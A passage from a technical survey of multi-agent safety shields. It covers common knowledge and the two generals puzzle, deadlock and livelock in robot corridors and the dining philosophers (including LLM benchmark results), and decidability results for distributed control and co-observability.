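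The difference matters when the lists depend on it. Suppose only one valve may be open at a time. The shield can let agent 1 open valve 1 if valve 2 is closed. But if agent 2 has just opened valve 2, which must stay open for two more seconds, agent 1 has to wait. It is also dangerous for agents to disagree about the internal state. Suppose the shield gives agent 1 priority in internal state g and agent 2 priority in g′. If agent 1 assumes g while agent 2 assumes g′, both may go first, as if they had never agreed on a priority.

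Melcer and colleagues call a shield *unambiguous* if each agent's local shield can determine its next internal state without direct knowledge of what the other agents did. The next observation is enough if it always distinguishes between the internal states that the permitted joint actions can lead to. This condition holds trivially when each observation corresponds to only one internal state, and therefore for every shield without memory. It also holds for their grid collision shield, where the agents' relative position determines the internal state. An agent need not observe everything directly, since in a task with momentum their shields compute the agents' relative speed from successive positions.

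Keeping a shield unambiguous can require excluding actions that are otherwise acceptable. In one worked example, the actions already on the lists lead to internal state 2. Allowing one more action for agent 2 would make state 4 possible as well, and the agents might then receive an observation that fits both states. The algorithm leaves that action out only because of this ambiguity.

All this assumes that the agents share the observations on which the shield depends. Melcer and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when agents have very different views. One can then treat the shield's memory as part of the state. An agent must then choose only actions that appear on its lists for every combination of world state and shield memory that it cannot rule out. If it loses track of the shield's memory, it has more such combinations to consider.

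### Why shields for a single observer do not carry over

Partial observation is a familiar problem for single agents, and researchers have a good remedy for it. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, let the shield keep a belief set B, the set of states that the agent still considers possible. After the agent takes action a and observes z, the new set is

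B′ = {s′ : some s in B can lead to s′ under a, and s′ can produce z}.

The safety game then runs on belief sets instead of states. A belief set is winning if the agent has some way of acting that meets the safety requirement from every state in the set. The shield permits an action in B if every belief set that can follow is winning too:

shield(B) = {a : B′ is winning for every observation z that can follow a}.

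The shield uses only the set of possible states, not how likely each state is, so the designer doesn't need to know the probabilities. The drawback is size, since a model with m states has 2ᵐ − 1 possible belief sets. In six test tasks, a standard learning algorithm broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes without a shield, and in none with one. In one task, an agent with a short range of vision has to evade a faster robot and can scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the agent's belief set grows too large for some moves to be safe, the shield blocks those moves, and scanning makes the set small again.

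Carr and colleagues' 2025 compositional method reduces the computation this approach needs by dividing the state space into regions, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computing a sub-shield for each. It is a single-agent method, since all the sub-shields belong to one agent, which carries its belief set from region to region. The paper describes work on multi-agent shields as separate and complementary.

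If each member of a team has its own copy of such a shield, the first update is already a problem, because the formula for B′ uses the action that changed the state. That is now the joint action, and agent i knows only its own part of it. Agent i can allow for everything the others might have done, but then its belief set grows quickly. To rule out any of their possible actions, it has to know which actions their shields permit, and that depends on what the others have observed.

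Better tracking of the state would not settle which action is safe. When agent 1 can tell "alike" from "different", its belief set contains only the true state, so no estimator could improve on it. But in "alike", the safe action is whichever one agent 2 plays, and agent 1 cannot determine that from the state. An agreed rule can settle the choice, but which rules work depends on what agent 2 can tell apart. If only agent 2 could tell the two states apart, the designer would have to use the first or last row of the table, and agent 1's action would have to stay fixed.

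For shields that use the current observation, the requirement is that

U₁(o₁) × … × Uₙ(oₙ) ⊆ Safe(s)

for every state s that can arise and every combination of observations the agents may receive in it, with no list empty. An agent's list therefore has to fit the others' lists in all the states that *they* confuse, including some that the agent itself has already ruled out. Melcer and colleagues make the same criticism of the belief-set methods, which assume one observer and have no means of coordinating several.

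### Common knowledge and the coordinated attack

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines terms for describing beliefs about beliefs. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that the agent cannot tell from the actual one. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. These situations form a graph, with a link between two situations whenever some agent in the group cannot tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge in a situation exactly when it holds in every situation connected to that one by a chain of links.

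In the example with private signals, the agents must act differently only if both signals are 1. If both signals are 0, each agent knows that they must act alike. But agent 1 cannot rule out that agent 2's signal is 1, and in that case agent 2 could not rule out that both signals are 1. So neither agent knows that the other knows they must act alike, and the requirement is not common knowledge because this chain of possibilities reaches a situation where they must act differently.

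Exchanging messages may not solve this problem if messages can be lost. Halpern and Moses discuss an old computer science puzzle about two generals camped on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack simultaneously, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no initial plan to attack, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn" but cannot be sure that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B cannot be sure that the acknowledgement arrived, so A must acknowledge it in turn, and so on.

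No number of messages is enough to guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose some protocol works with k + 1 delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the receiver must attack even if it doesn't arrive, since otherwise the sender might attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and k messages are enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, but the generals do not attack without any messages. Under any protocol that ensures neither general attacks alone, neither ever attacks, even if every message is delivered.

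This follows from two theorems. The first is that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. The second is that when messages may fail to arrive or may take arbitrarily long, the only facts that become common knowledge are those that would also have become common knowledge, with the same starting conditions and clocks, if no message had arrived. Each delivered message can add another level of "A knows that B knows", but common knowledge requires every level.

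The result applies only to guaranteed coordination. Halpern and Moses note that the generals can make a lone attack very unlikely under suitable assumptions about message delivery. If A sends three messengers, each with an independent 10% chance of capture, and B attacks if any of them arrives, A attacks alone one time in a thousand. The puzzle also depends on a lone attack being disastrous. In the corridor, one robot can safely enter the gap while the other waits, so a robot that waits for permission loses only time if the message never arrives.

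The most important premise for shields is that the generals start without a plan. If they had agreed the day before to attack at dawn, and their clocks matched, they could have attacked together without sending anyone. This is consistent with the theorems. Halpern and Moses point out that if all processors share a global clock, at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. They also allow for information that someone puts into the processors before they join the system. Local shields that one designer computes together and installs in every agent are information of this kind.

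A pre-agreed rule can therefore make agents switch actions together at a set time or on a signal that they are certain to receive together, but it cannot guarantee that they switch together in response to something only one of them has seen. If general A notices at midnight that the enemy has received reinforcements, A has no sure way of calling off the attack for both generals. But many situations don't require both agents to change. When only agent 1 can tell "alike" from "different", the agents are safe even though the state never becomes common knowledge. They need common knowledge only of the rule that fixes agent 2's action, because agent 1 can do all the adapting.

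## Collisions, deadlocks and livelocks: three ways a group fails

A rule that prevents every collision may still leave the agents stuck. Suppose the corridor has five cells in a row and now has a passing bay, an extra cell that opens only onto cell 3. Robot 1 has to get from cell 2 to cell 5, and Robot 2 from cell 4 to cell 1. They must not share a cell or swap cells. Both robots see the whole corridor, so if they get stuck, missing information is not the cause.

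The robots can pass each other and arrive in five steps. Robot 1 enters cell 3 while robot 2 waits, then moves into the bay as robot 2 enters cell 3. Robot 2 moves on to cell 2, robot 1 comes out of the bay behind it, and both continue to their targets. Since this plan exists, any failure comes from the way the robots choose their actions.

### Three rules for the same corridor

Suppose both robots follow the same rule, and consider three plausible ones:

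- Go if empty: step forward whenever the cell ahead is empty.
- Go if certain: step into a cell only if the other robot cannot be there at the end of the step.
- Give way and return: step back if only one empty cell separates the robots, and step forward if there is more room.

| Rule | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go if empty | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | – | – | collision |
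| Go if certain | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | standoff |
| Give way and return | 2, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 4 | 1, 5 | livelock |

In a collision, the system enters a forbidden state. In a deadlock, no agent moves from some step on, although at least one has not reached its target. In a livelock, the agents keep moving forever, but from some step on none of them reaches a target, although at least one still has to.

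Under "go if certain", no sequence of permitted moves gets the robots past each other, even if one backs away. Suppose robot 2 retreats to cell 5, which lets robot 1 enter the bay. Robot 2 can then return to cell 4 but go no further, because robot 1 could step out into cell 3 at the same moment. Robot 1 cannot leave the bay for the same reason. The same conflict over cell 3 arises if robot 2 uses the bay instead.

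On a grid, a deadlock is a loop of one state and a livelock is a longer loop. There are finitely many states, so some state must recur. If the robots' rules are deterministic and depend only on the current state, everything that followed that state recurs too.

### Safety and liveness

A collision violates a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens. Like any safety violation, it occurs at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Deadlocks and livelocks violate a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A liveness violation can't be identified at any particular step, because robots that have waited for a thousand steps might still move at the next one.

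A shield is computed backward from bad states, and a standoff contains none. The robots' positions in the standoff are also the first state of the successful plan. Robots that never move therefore satisfy the shield. One of the shields that Yang and Yoshida tested comes close to this by often forcing agents to stay in their original cells. It prevented every collision, but few of the randomly acting teams ever reached their destinations.

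Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) survey robots that have to get past each other in doorways, hallways and similar places in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*. They report that roboticists often see robots stop moving for safety. General navigation methods typically treat safety as a hard constraint and liveness as a soft one, which works less well where robots compete for a narrow space.

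Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. If the robots violate "both robots arrive within twenty steps", they do so at a definite step, so a designer can add a step counter to the state and mark late states as bad. A central shield then forbids any wait that would make the robots miss the deadline. Deadlines make coordination harder for local shields. When exactly five steps remain and the robots are in cells 2 and 4, only two joint actions still allow both to arrive in time, (right, stay) and (stay, left). One robot must move while the other waits, so in any safe pair of local shields, each robot's list of allowed actions contains only one action.

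### Formal deadlock and the standoff

In the theory of shields, "deadlock" has a narrower meaning than in robotics. Melcer and colleagues call an action legal in a state if the model has at least one successor for it, and they call a state with no legal actions a deadlock. A robot that has finished its task does not count as deadlocked, since the designer can add a transition from the final state to itself. The standoff in the corridor isn't a deadlock in this sense either, because (stay, stay) is legal at every step.

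A shield that avoids formal deadlocks always leaves a single agent something safe to do, but avoiding them is not enough to keep a group safe. Suppose one empty cell separates two robots, and the designer makes only the joint action in which they collide illegal. The state is not a deadlock, because the other joint actions are still legal. But if each robot's list of allowed actions is unrestricted, the robots can still pick the illegal joint action.

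Melcer and colleagues (2024) therefore apply the product-set condition to legality as well. No agent's list of allowed actions may be empty, and every combination of listed actions must be legal. They prove that a shield with this property also avoids formal deadlocks. It may still allow a standoff, since two lists that contain only "stay" meet the requirement.

### Freedom from deadlock does not compose

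Supervisory control, an older theory related to shielding, explains why a team's combined rules can block the agents even if each part alone never does. A supervisor in this theory disables some of the events that could happen next in a system, such as a machine starting a job. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, describes a system by the sequences of events it can produce and marks those that complete a task. The system is nonblocking if every sequence it can produce can be continued to complete a task. For example, a machine that can be idle, working or broken down is nonblocking if it can always return to idle.

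Suppose two warehouse robots each need both a loading dock and a lift at once. Robot 1 takes the dock first, robot 2 takes the lift first, and each keeps what it takes until its job is done. One supervisor lets only one robot at a time use the dock, and another does the same for the lift. If only the dock supervisor is active, the robots can share the lift, so robot 1 can always finish and free the dock. If only the lift supervisor is active, robot 2 can finish in the same way. With both active, robot 1 may take the dock while robot 2 takes the lift, and then neither can finish.

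Wonham and Ramadge (1988), in *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, study when designers can build control from separate modules like these. The modules must not conflict. Let L₁ and L₂ be the sets of completed sequences that the two supervisors permit, and let pre(L) contain every beginning of a sequence in L. The supervisors do not conflict if

pre(L₁ ∩ L₂) = pre(L₁) ∩ pre(L₂).

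The left side contains the sequences that can still end in a completion both supervisors permit. The right side contains the sequences that each supervisor could still let end in some completion, though not necessarily the same one. "Robot 1 takes the dock, robot 2 takes the lift" belongs to the right side but not the left. Checking each supervisor separately cannot reveal this difference, because it depends on both.

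*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a 2025 thesis, cites a classic 1971 result that a resource deadlock requires four conditions at once. In the warehouse, each resource serves one robot at a time, robots keep what they have while they wait for more, nothing can take it from them, and the waiting forms a circle. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock. For instance, if both robots must take the dock before the lift, the circle cannot form.

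Another remedy is to add a component that resolves the conflict. Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune propose coordinating filters and show that supervisors combined with suitable filters are safe and nonblocking. However, Feng, Cai and Wonham (2009) point out in *A structural approach to the nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that the number of states in the combined model can explode, which makes nonblocking hard to verify. They look for smaller models that preserve this property.

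Nonblocking is also weaker than the liveness a team needs, because it requires only that the agents always *can* finish. If the corridor's shields permit the five-step plan from every state the robots can reach, the system is nonblocking, but two robots that only ever step back and return are still in a livelock.

### The dining philosophers

The dining philosophers problem, which Dijkstra introduced in the 1960s, shows how identical agents competing for resources can deadlock. N philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. Suppose they all start in the same state, act simultaneously and follow the same deterministic rule. If the rule tells them to pick up the left fork first, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour to put down the other.

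No other rule of this kind does better. If all the philosophers are in the same situation at one step, they take the same action and are again in the same situation at the next. So if one ever eats, all N eat at once, which would take 2N forks when the table has only N.

Lehmann and Rabin showed in 1981 that random choice solves the problem without giving any philosopher a special role. Each philosopher tosses a coin to decide which fork to take first. If the second fork is not free, the philosopher puts the first one back and tosses again. With probability 1, somebody eventually eats. If no forks are taken and all N philosophers make their first attempt at the same time, they each get exactly one fork only if all choose left or all choose right. The chance of this is 2/2ᴺ, or 1 in 16 for five philosophers, and even then they can put the forks back and try again.

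The philosophers can retry at random because a conflicting attempt does no harm. If two of them reach for the same fork, one gets it and the other gets nothing. Every joint action is safe, so the product-set condition holds with unrestricted lists, and bad luck only causes delay. In the corridor, two robots collide if they both try to enter cell 3, and independent coin tosses leave some chance of this at every meeting. Restricting the tosses to moves that are certain to be safe does not solve the problem, because no sequence of such moves gets the robots past each other.

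### Language models as philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. The models play the philosophers, all choosing at the same moment whether to take the left fork, take the right fork, release or wait. Each observes only its own two forks and its own hunger and meals. If two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. An episode counts as deadlocked if at any point all the forks are taken and nobody has two, or if 30 steps pass before everyone has eaten enough.

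With five philosophers and no messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that picked legal actions at random deadlocked in 13%. No model clearly beat random play, though with 20 to 30 episodes per model, the difference between GPT-5.2 and random play could be due to chance. All five models are now dated, so the results are more useful for comparing rules than for judging current models.

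The researchers then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed only its instructions.

| Instruction | Episodes deadlocked | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Default: the goal in neutral terms | 90% | 0.146 |
| Reason about what the others will do | 5% | 0.585 |
| Sometimes wait a turn or two, at random | 0% | 0.275 |
| Even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, odd-numbered the left | 0% | 0.733 |

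Random waiting and the numbered order both break the symmetry, but the numbered order produced more than twice as many meals as random waiting. Messages helped only when the agents had time to settle who would do what. One round of messages before each action left the deadlock rate at 87%, while three rounds brought it to zero. Each rate of zero comes from 20 episodes, so the true rate could be as high as about 16%.

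Taking turns also removes the symmetry, because each philosopher sees what the previous one did. With turn-taking, four of the six kinds of agent, including the random one, had no deadlocks, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of episodes. In the failed episodes, it chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, and time ran out before the philosophers collected two forks or released the ones they had.

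A second experiment shows that a score can reward a team for avoiding deadlock even when the team achieves nothing. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, had newer models take turns in random order. An episode earned 1 point for ending without deadlock and up to 0.5 for meals, with small deductions for unequal meals and for idle "think" actions. At a table of five, Mistral-Small 24B averaged 0.827 without a single meal, while GPT-5.4, whose philosophers did eat, averaged only 0.454. A small DeepSeek model earned 1.0 in every setting because the software could not interpret its output as actions, so its philosophers never picked up a fork.

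### Standoffs and oscillation among robots

Robots in continuous space often use control barrier functions, which work much like a post-posed shield. In Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, the function for robots i and j is

h = ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² − D²,

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the robots' positions and D is the minimum distance between them. The robots are safe as long as h ≥ 0. The controller enforces dh/dt ≥ −γh for some constant γ > 0, so the closer the robots get, the more slowly they may approach each other. Each robot takes responsibility for half of this requirement and picks the velocity closest to the one it wants that meets its half. Together the two halves guarantee safety, whatever the robots want.

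Grover and colleagues prove that two such robots always end in deadlock if they face each other on a line and each has its target beyond the other. Both move freely at first, then one reaches its limit, and later the other does too. From then on, dh/dt = −γh, so h decays as e^(−γt). The distance between the robots approaches D without falling below it, and they slow to a halt short of their targets.

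This happens even if one robot pursues its target more aggressively than the other. The difference changes only which robot reaches its limit first. Each robot's intended motion and the barrier's corrections lie along the same line, so nothing moves the robots sideways. An asymmetry therefore helps only if it changes where each robot goes. The paper also proves that three identical robots at the corners of an equilateral triangle get stuck if each has to cross to the opposite side. In an experiment, three small wheeled robots got stuck this way until someone intervened. A small push can free such robots, but they may get stuck again.

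Livelocks also arise in methods based on velocity obstacles. A robot using the original method avoids every velocity that would lead to a collision if the other robots kept their current velocities. Two robots that meet head-on may both swerve off the collision course, then both turn back onto it because the way is now clear. This is "give way and return" in continuous space. According to Grover and colleagues, a later version, reciprocal velocity obstacles, avoids these oscillations by sharing the correction between the robots. However, Chandra and colleagues note that robots using reciprocal methods can still stall in doorways, or when they meet head-on in hallways, unless a priority rule breaks the symmetry.

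### Getting out of a standoff without a central controller

One approach lets robots act separately until they get stuck and then has the nearby ones plan together. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), joint planning starts when neighbouring robots slow down without making progress or when a robot fails to reach its next waypoint within a time limit. Only the robots involved switch to joint path-finding. Chandra and colleagues describe an earlier hybrid in which the robots share their states and all solve the same small planning problem, so they arrive at the same plan without a central controller. In some tests, this raised the success rate from 15% to 99%.

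Resolving a deadlock can cause a livelock. The 2025 thesis on deadlock handling describes robots that resolve one deadlock by reversing who waits for whom. This creates a second deadlock, and resolving that one leads back to the first. The hybrid framework guards against this by keeping the selected robots in joint planning for a fixed number of steps.

Livelocks are harder to detect than deadlocks because the robots are still moving. In continuous space, a robot may return to the same position facing another way, so looking for a repeated state is not enough. The planner in *db-LaCAM* (2025) checks whether a robot's estimated distance to its goal keeps rising and falling. If it does, the planner gives the robot a more varied set of movements, including sideways ones.

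Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, aim to prevent standoffs from lasting in the first place, without communication or fixed priorities. Each robot keeps to its planned path and changes only its speed. A number zᵢ determines whether robot i speeds up (zᵢ > 0) or slows down (zᵢ < 0), and it changes according to

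τ dzᵢ/dt = −ρzᵢ + tanh(uᵢhᵢ).

Here hᵢ summarises the robot's current conflicts. It is positive if the robot is on course to reach the contested places first and negative if others are. The factor uᵢ, which grows as zᵢ moves away from zero, sets how strongly the robot responds. The constant τ sets how quickly zᵢ changes, and ρ sets how strongly it returns to zero.

If all the robots would arrive at the same time, every hᵢ is zero and no robot changes speed. Small differences between them die out when the conflict is mild but grow once it becomes dangerous, because a robot that is slightly ahead then speeds up while the others slow down. This makes the tie unstable, and the robots settle into an order. If the order takes time to emerge, a robot that is behind can stop before the contested stretch. Noise can safely break the tie, as a coin toss can among the philosophers, because an unresolved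 tie only causes delay.

Under their assumptions, Sinhmar and colleagues prove that the robots never collide and that every conflict clears in finite time, without deadlock or livelock. In 250 simulated runs with 4 to 32 robots, every robot reached its goal safely, and every method they compared against had a lower success rate. They also tested six real robots, using a motion-capture system to supply the positions. One robot passed first in one trial and last in another, although each robot's starting position differed by at most 2.5 centimetres between the two.

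The proof assumes that every robot uses this controller, senses the others early enough and can resolve the conflict by changing speed alone. It excludes head-on meetings, where neither robot can get past by changing speed. In the corridor, one robot has to turn off its direct path into the bay, and the method leaves that decision to a separate path planner.

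## When safe local rules exist, and how hard it is to find out

For the two agents with private signals, four equations were enough to show that no local rule is safe. A model with thousands of states needs a general method. Melcer and colleagues posed the general question in 2024. The designer has a finite model, a list of the observations each agent may receive in each state, and a set of bad states. Do local shields that use only the current observation exist such that

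1. the group never reaches a bad state as long as every agent picks from its list, and
2. in every state the group can reach, whatever the agents observe there, no list is empty and every combination of listed actions is legal?

Without the second condition, empty lists would count as a solution, since a group that cannot act cannot collide.

### Rules without memory

Suppose two agents have five actions and ten possible observations each. Five actions allow 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty lists of permitted actions. An agent needs one list per observation, so it has 31¹⁰ possible local shields, and the two agents together have 31²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁹, possible pairs of shields. To check one pair, a computer follows every permitted joint action from the initial states and looks for bad states and illegal actions. Trying all pairs therefore always gives an answer, but at a billion pairs per second it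 would take about 20 trillion years.

A designer who only wants to know whether a safe pair exists can skip most of these candidates. Removing actions from a list never makes a safe pair unsafe as long as one action remains, so if any safe pair exists, there is one with a single action on every list. That leaves 5²⁰ candidates, or about 10¹⁴, which the same computer could check in little more than a day. With twenty observations per agent, the number rises to 5⁴⁰, or about 10²⁸.

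Probably no fast method can decide for every model whether safe local rules exist, because the problem includes map colouring. Suppose each agent privately receives the name of a country and answers with one of three colours. If both receive the same country, they must give the same colour, and if they receive neighbouring countries, they must give different ones. The first requirement forces both agents to use the same colouring, and the second forces that colouring to give neighbours different colours. Safe local rules therefore exist exactly when three colours are enough for the map. Deciding this is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can find memoryless shields in general unless P = NP.

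Sometimes memory would not help. If the agents receive a new pair of countries at every step, their answers at the first step must be safe for every possible pair, so they can use the same rule at all later steps. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2013) prove this in *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments* for any safety requirement that applies to each step separately, provided the environment may send any inputs at any step. Deciding whether a safe rule exists is NEXPTIME-complete in their setting. Their inputs are binary variables, and twenty of these produce about a million possible observations.

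### Rules that use the whole history

With one remembered observation, each agent in the example has to prepare for 110 cases, ten at the first step and a hundred afterwards. This gives 5²²⁰ (about 10¹⁵⁴) pairs of single-action rules, which is still finite. The designer can then try two remembered observations, then three, and so on. This search will eventually find a shield if some fixed number is enough. Otherwise it never ends, and the designer cannot tell from the failures so far whether to continue.

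A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer on every input. For a single agent, the safety problem is decidable even with unlimited history, because a belief set summarizes the history and a finite model has only finitely many belief sets. In a group, an agent's best action may also depend on what the others have observed and on what they can infer about its observations. In general, no finite summary covers all of this.

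Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, study this problem for networks of processors. Given the connections between the processors and a specification in temporal logic, a language for requiring that something always holds or eventually happens, the designer must find a finite-state program for each processor so that, running in step, they meet the specification for every possible input. Whether such programs exist is undecidable even for two processors that receive separate inputs and cannot communicate. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard, in *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies*, credit Peterson and Reif with proving a similar result for games in 1979.

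### How two agents can be forced to run a computation

The proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers with a finite program and an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt. The proof turns any given machine into a safety problem for two agents, so that an algorithm for the safety problem would also decide whether the machine halts.

Chatterjee and colleagues give a version that is fairly easy to follow. A snapshot of the machine is a line of text that records the tape, the position of the machine's head and its internal state. Two agents each have to dictate the machine's successive snapshots, one letter at a time. At every step, each agent receives a private signal. On "next" it gives the next letter, and on "stall" it gives a blank. A checker that neither agent can observe enforces these rules:

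- Both agents begin with the correct first two snapshots.
- When the agents have dictated the same number of letters, their texts agree.
- Suppose agent 1 is one snapshot ahead, and its current snapshot follows from agent 2's by one step of the machine. Then the next snapshot that agent 1 dictates must follow from agent 2's next one in the same way.

The checker needs only a small, fixed amount of memory. One step of the machine changes only the text around its head, so the checker can compare two snapshots letter by letter as they arrive.

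Neither agent sees the other's signals, so agent 1 cannot tell whether agent 2 is level with it or one snapshot behind, and its text must pass the test in both cases. Suppose the first k snapshots are always correct. The environment can stall agent 2 so that it dictates snapshot k while agent 1 dictates snapshot k + 1. Since snapshot k is correct, the third rule forces snapshot k + 1 to be correct. By induction, both agents must dictate the machine's true computation.

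The designer then adds one more rule, that no agent may ever dictate a snapshot in which the machine has halted. The agents can stay safe by dictating the machine's computation if it runs forever, but they must eventually break a rule if it halts. So safe local rules exist exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

If the machine keeps using more tape, the agents need more and more memory to output its contents. Berwanger and colleagues credit Janin with showing in 2007 that a solution may exist even when no finite-state device can carry it out. Chatterjee and colleagues prove, for a related arrangement with a third processor, that the problem remains undecidable when agents are restricted to finite memory. So no general formula can determine how much memory is enough, because a designer could then decide the problem by trying every rule within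 that limit.

*Consensus Game Acceptors and Iterated Transductions* (2015) proves undecidability for games in which the players make only one simultaneous decision, so such proofs do not require long dictation.

### Two observers and a set of dominoes

Observation problems can be undecidable even if nobody has to act. In *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* (2001), Tripakis considers several observers who each see only some of the events in a sequence. As Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2018) describe the problem, a coordinator receives all the observers' records and must decide whether the sequence belongs to a given set. Tripakis proves that whether the coordinator can always decide correctly is a decidable question for one observer but undecidable for two or more.

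A puzzle called Post's correspondence problem explains the difference. Each domino has a word on its top half and another on its bottom half, and there are unlimited copies of each domino. The aim is to place dominoes in a row so that the words along the top spell the same text as the words along the bottom.

| Domino | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | baa |
| 2 | ab | aa |
| 3 | bba | bb |

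The row 3, 2, 3, 1 is a solution, since both halves spell "bbaabbbaa". No algorithm can decide for every set of dominoes whether a solution exists.

Suppose a device secretly chooses "top" or "bottom", then picks dominoes one after another and emits each domino's number followed by the letters on the chosen half. One observer sees only the numbers and the other only the letters. If the device picks 3, 2, 3, 1, each observer's record is the same for both choices, so the coordinator cannot tell which half the device chose. The coordinator can always tell which half was chosen if and only if the puzzle has no solution. A single observer who saw the numbers and letters in their original order could identify the half in this example, because after "3, b, b" the next event is "a" if the device chose the top and "2" if it chose the bottom.

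### Which results cover pure safety

Pnueli and Rosner's specifications can include progress requirements as well as safety requirements, so their theorem alone does not settle the problem for a shield that only has to avoid bad states. For such a shield, the answer depends on the setting.

| Setting | Avoid bad states only | Also make progress |
|---|---|---|
| Local shields without memory | decidable | decidable |
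| Two agents with full histories, acting simultaneously | undecidable | undecidable |
| Decentralised supervisors | decidable | undecidable |
| Petri games with one environment player | decidable | undecidable |

The setting with full histories is the closest to shielding. In *Games with a Weak Adversary*, Chatterjee and Doyen (2014) describe it as a game on a finite graph in which players act simultaneously, each choosing actions based on their own observation history. They note that the problem is undecidable for two cooperating players even when the goal is only to avoid bad states. In the dictation example, the checker can be part of the model's hidden state, so that breaking a rule leads to a bad state.

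A supervisor, by contrast, may satisfy a safety rule trivially by blocking every event it can. Designers therefore often specify both behaviour that must remain possible and an outer limit that the system must not exceed. *Recent Results on Computational Issues in Supervisory Control* (Rohloff and Lafortune, 2003) describes an algorithm for deciding such problems. It computes the smallest behaviour that includes the required part and that local supervisors can enforce, then checks whether that behaviour stays within the limit. If the system must also be nonblocking, no algorithm works for every case, and the undecidability results of Tripakis (2004) and Thistle (2005) apply to this kind of problem. Shields cannot satisfy a rule by blocking everything, since every list must contain an action, and in the dictation example every action on "next" produces a letter.

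The Petri games in the table model processes that exchange everything they know whenever they synchronise. *Global Winning Conditions in Synthesis of Distributed Systems with Causal Memory* (2022) proves that it is decidable whether a bounded number of such processes can avoid bad global states when there is one environment player. The problem becomes undecidable if the processes must also reach certain states.

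The problem Melcer and colleagues pose is decidable, because their definition gives each agent one list per current observation and so leaves finitely many candidates. They attribute their algorithm's occasional failures to undecidability, citing Pnueli and Rosner, Tripakis, and Thistle, but the undecidability results concern the wider problem in which agents may use their whole histories. Their algorithm can miss a shield because it requires compatible lists even in states the finished shield would never reach. If an exhaustive search finds no memoryless shield, then none exists, but a shield with memory may still exist.

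### Planning for a fixed number of steps

The NEXP-completeness result for Dec-POMDPs in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* concerns a different question: whether a team can earn at least a given expected reward within a given number of steps. The fixed number of steps limits the length of the histories, so there are finitely many plans and the problem is decidable, though very hard.

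A team that maximizes expected reward may also accept some risk of collision in exchange for other gains. If a collision loses 100 points and a shortcut gains 10, a plan with a 1% chance of collision can still be optimal. A designer can rule out such trades by giving a reward of −1 for every bad state and 0 for everything else, then checking whether the team can achieve an expected reward of 0. This check shows whether the team can stay safe for a fixed number of steps, but not whether it can stay safe afterwards. Two robots may be safe for ten steps and then face an unavoidable collision at the eleventh.

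### Co-observability

Supervisory control has an exact test for whether local supervisors can enforce a given behaviour. *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) studies systems with global requirements and local supervisors. Each supervisor sees some events and can block some events, and an event cannot occur if any supervisor blocks it. The test relies on a property called co-observability.

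Let K be the set of permitted histories, and let Pᵢ(t) be the part of history t that supervisor i sees. Suppose a controllable event σ could follow a history t in K but would break the rule. K is co-observable if, in every such case, some supervisor i can block σ, and σ is forbidden after every history t′ in K with Pᵢ(t′) = Pᵢ(t). In other words, whenever an event must be blocked, at least one supervisor who can block it can be certain that blocking is necessary.

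Suppose a drawbridge has an operator on each side. Each sees only the boats on their own side, and either can stop the road traffic. If traffic must stop whenever a boat is waiting on either side, the rule is co-observable, because an operator who sees a boat knows enough to act. The rule is not co-observable if traffic must stop when boats are waiting on both sides but must be free to cross otherwise. When boats arrive on both sides, each operator sees one boat and cannot rule out that the other side is empty, in which case stopping the traffic would be wrong. This second rule becomes enforceable if the designer drops the requirement that traffic be free to cross when only one boat is waiting. The upstream operator can then stop traffic whenever a boat is waiting upstream.

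For nonblocking specifications, Rohloff and Lafortune state the theorem that local supervisors can produce exactly the specified behaviour if and only if it is co-observable, never requires blocking an event that no supervisor can block, and treats completed tasks consistently. Checking co-observability takes polynomial time for two supervisors. The method in Schmidt's course notes takes time proportional to |Y|³|X|, where Y is the set of states in the specification and X the set of states in the system, so 100 specification states and 1,000 system states give about a billion combinations. For an unlimited number of supervisors, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes a polynomial-time method unlikely.

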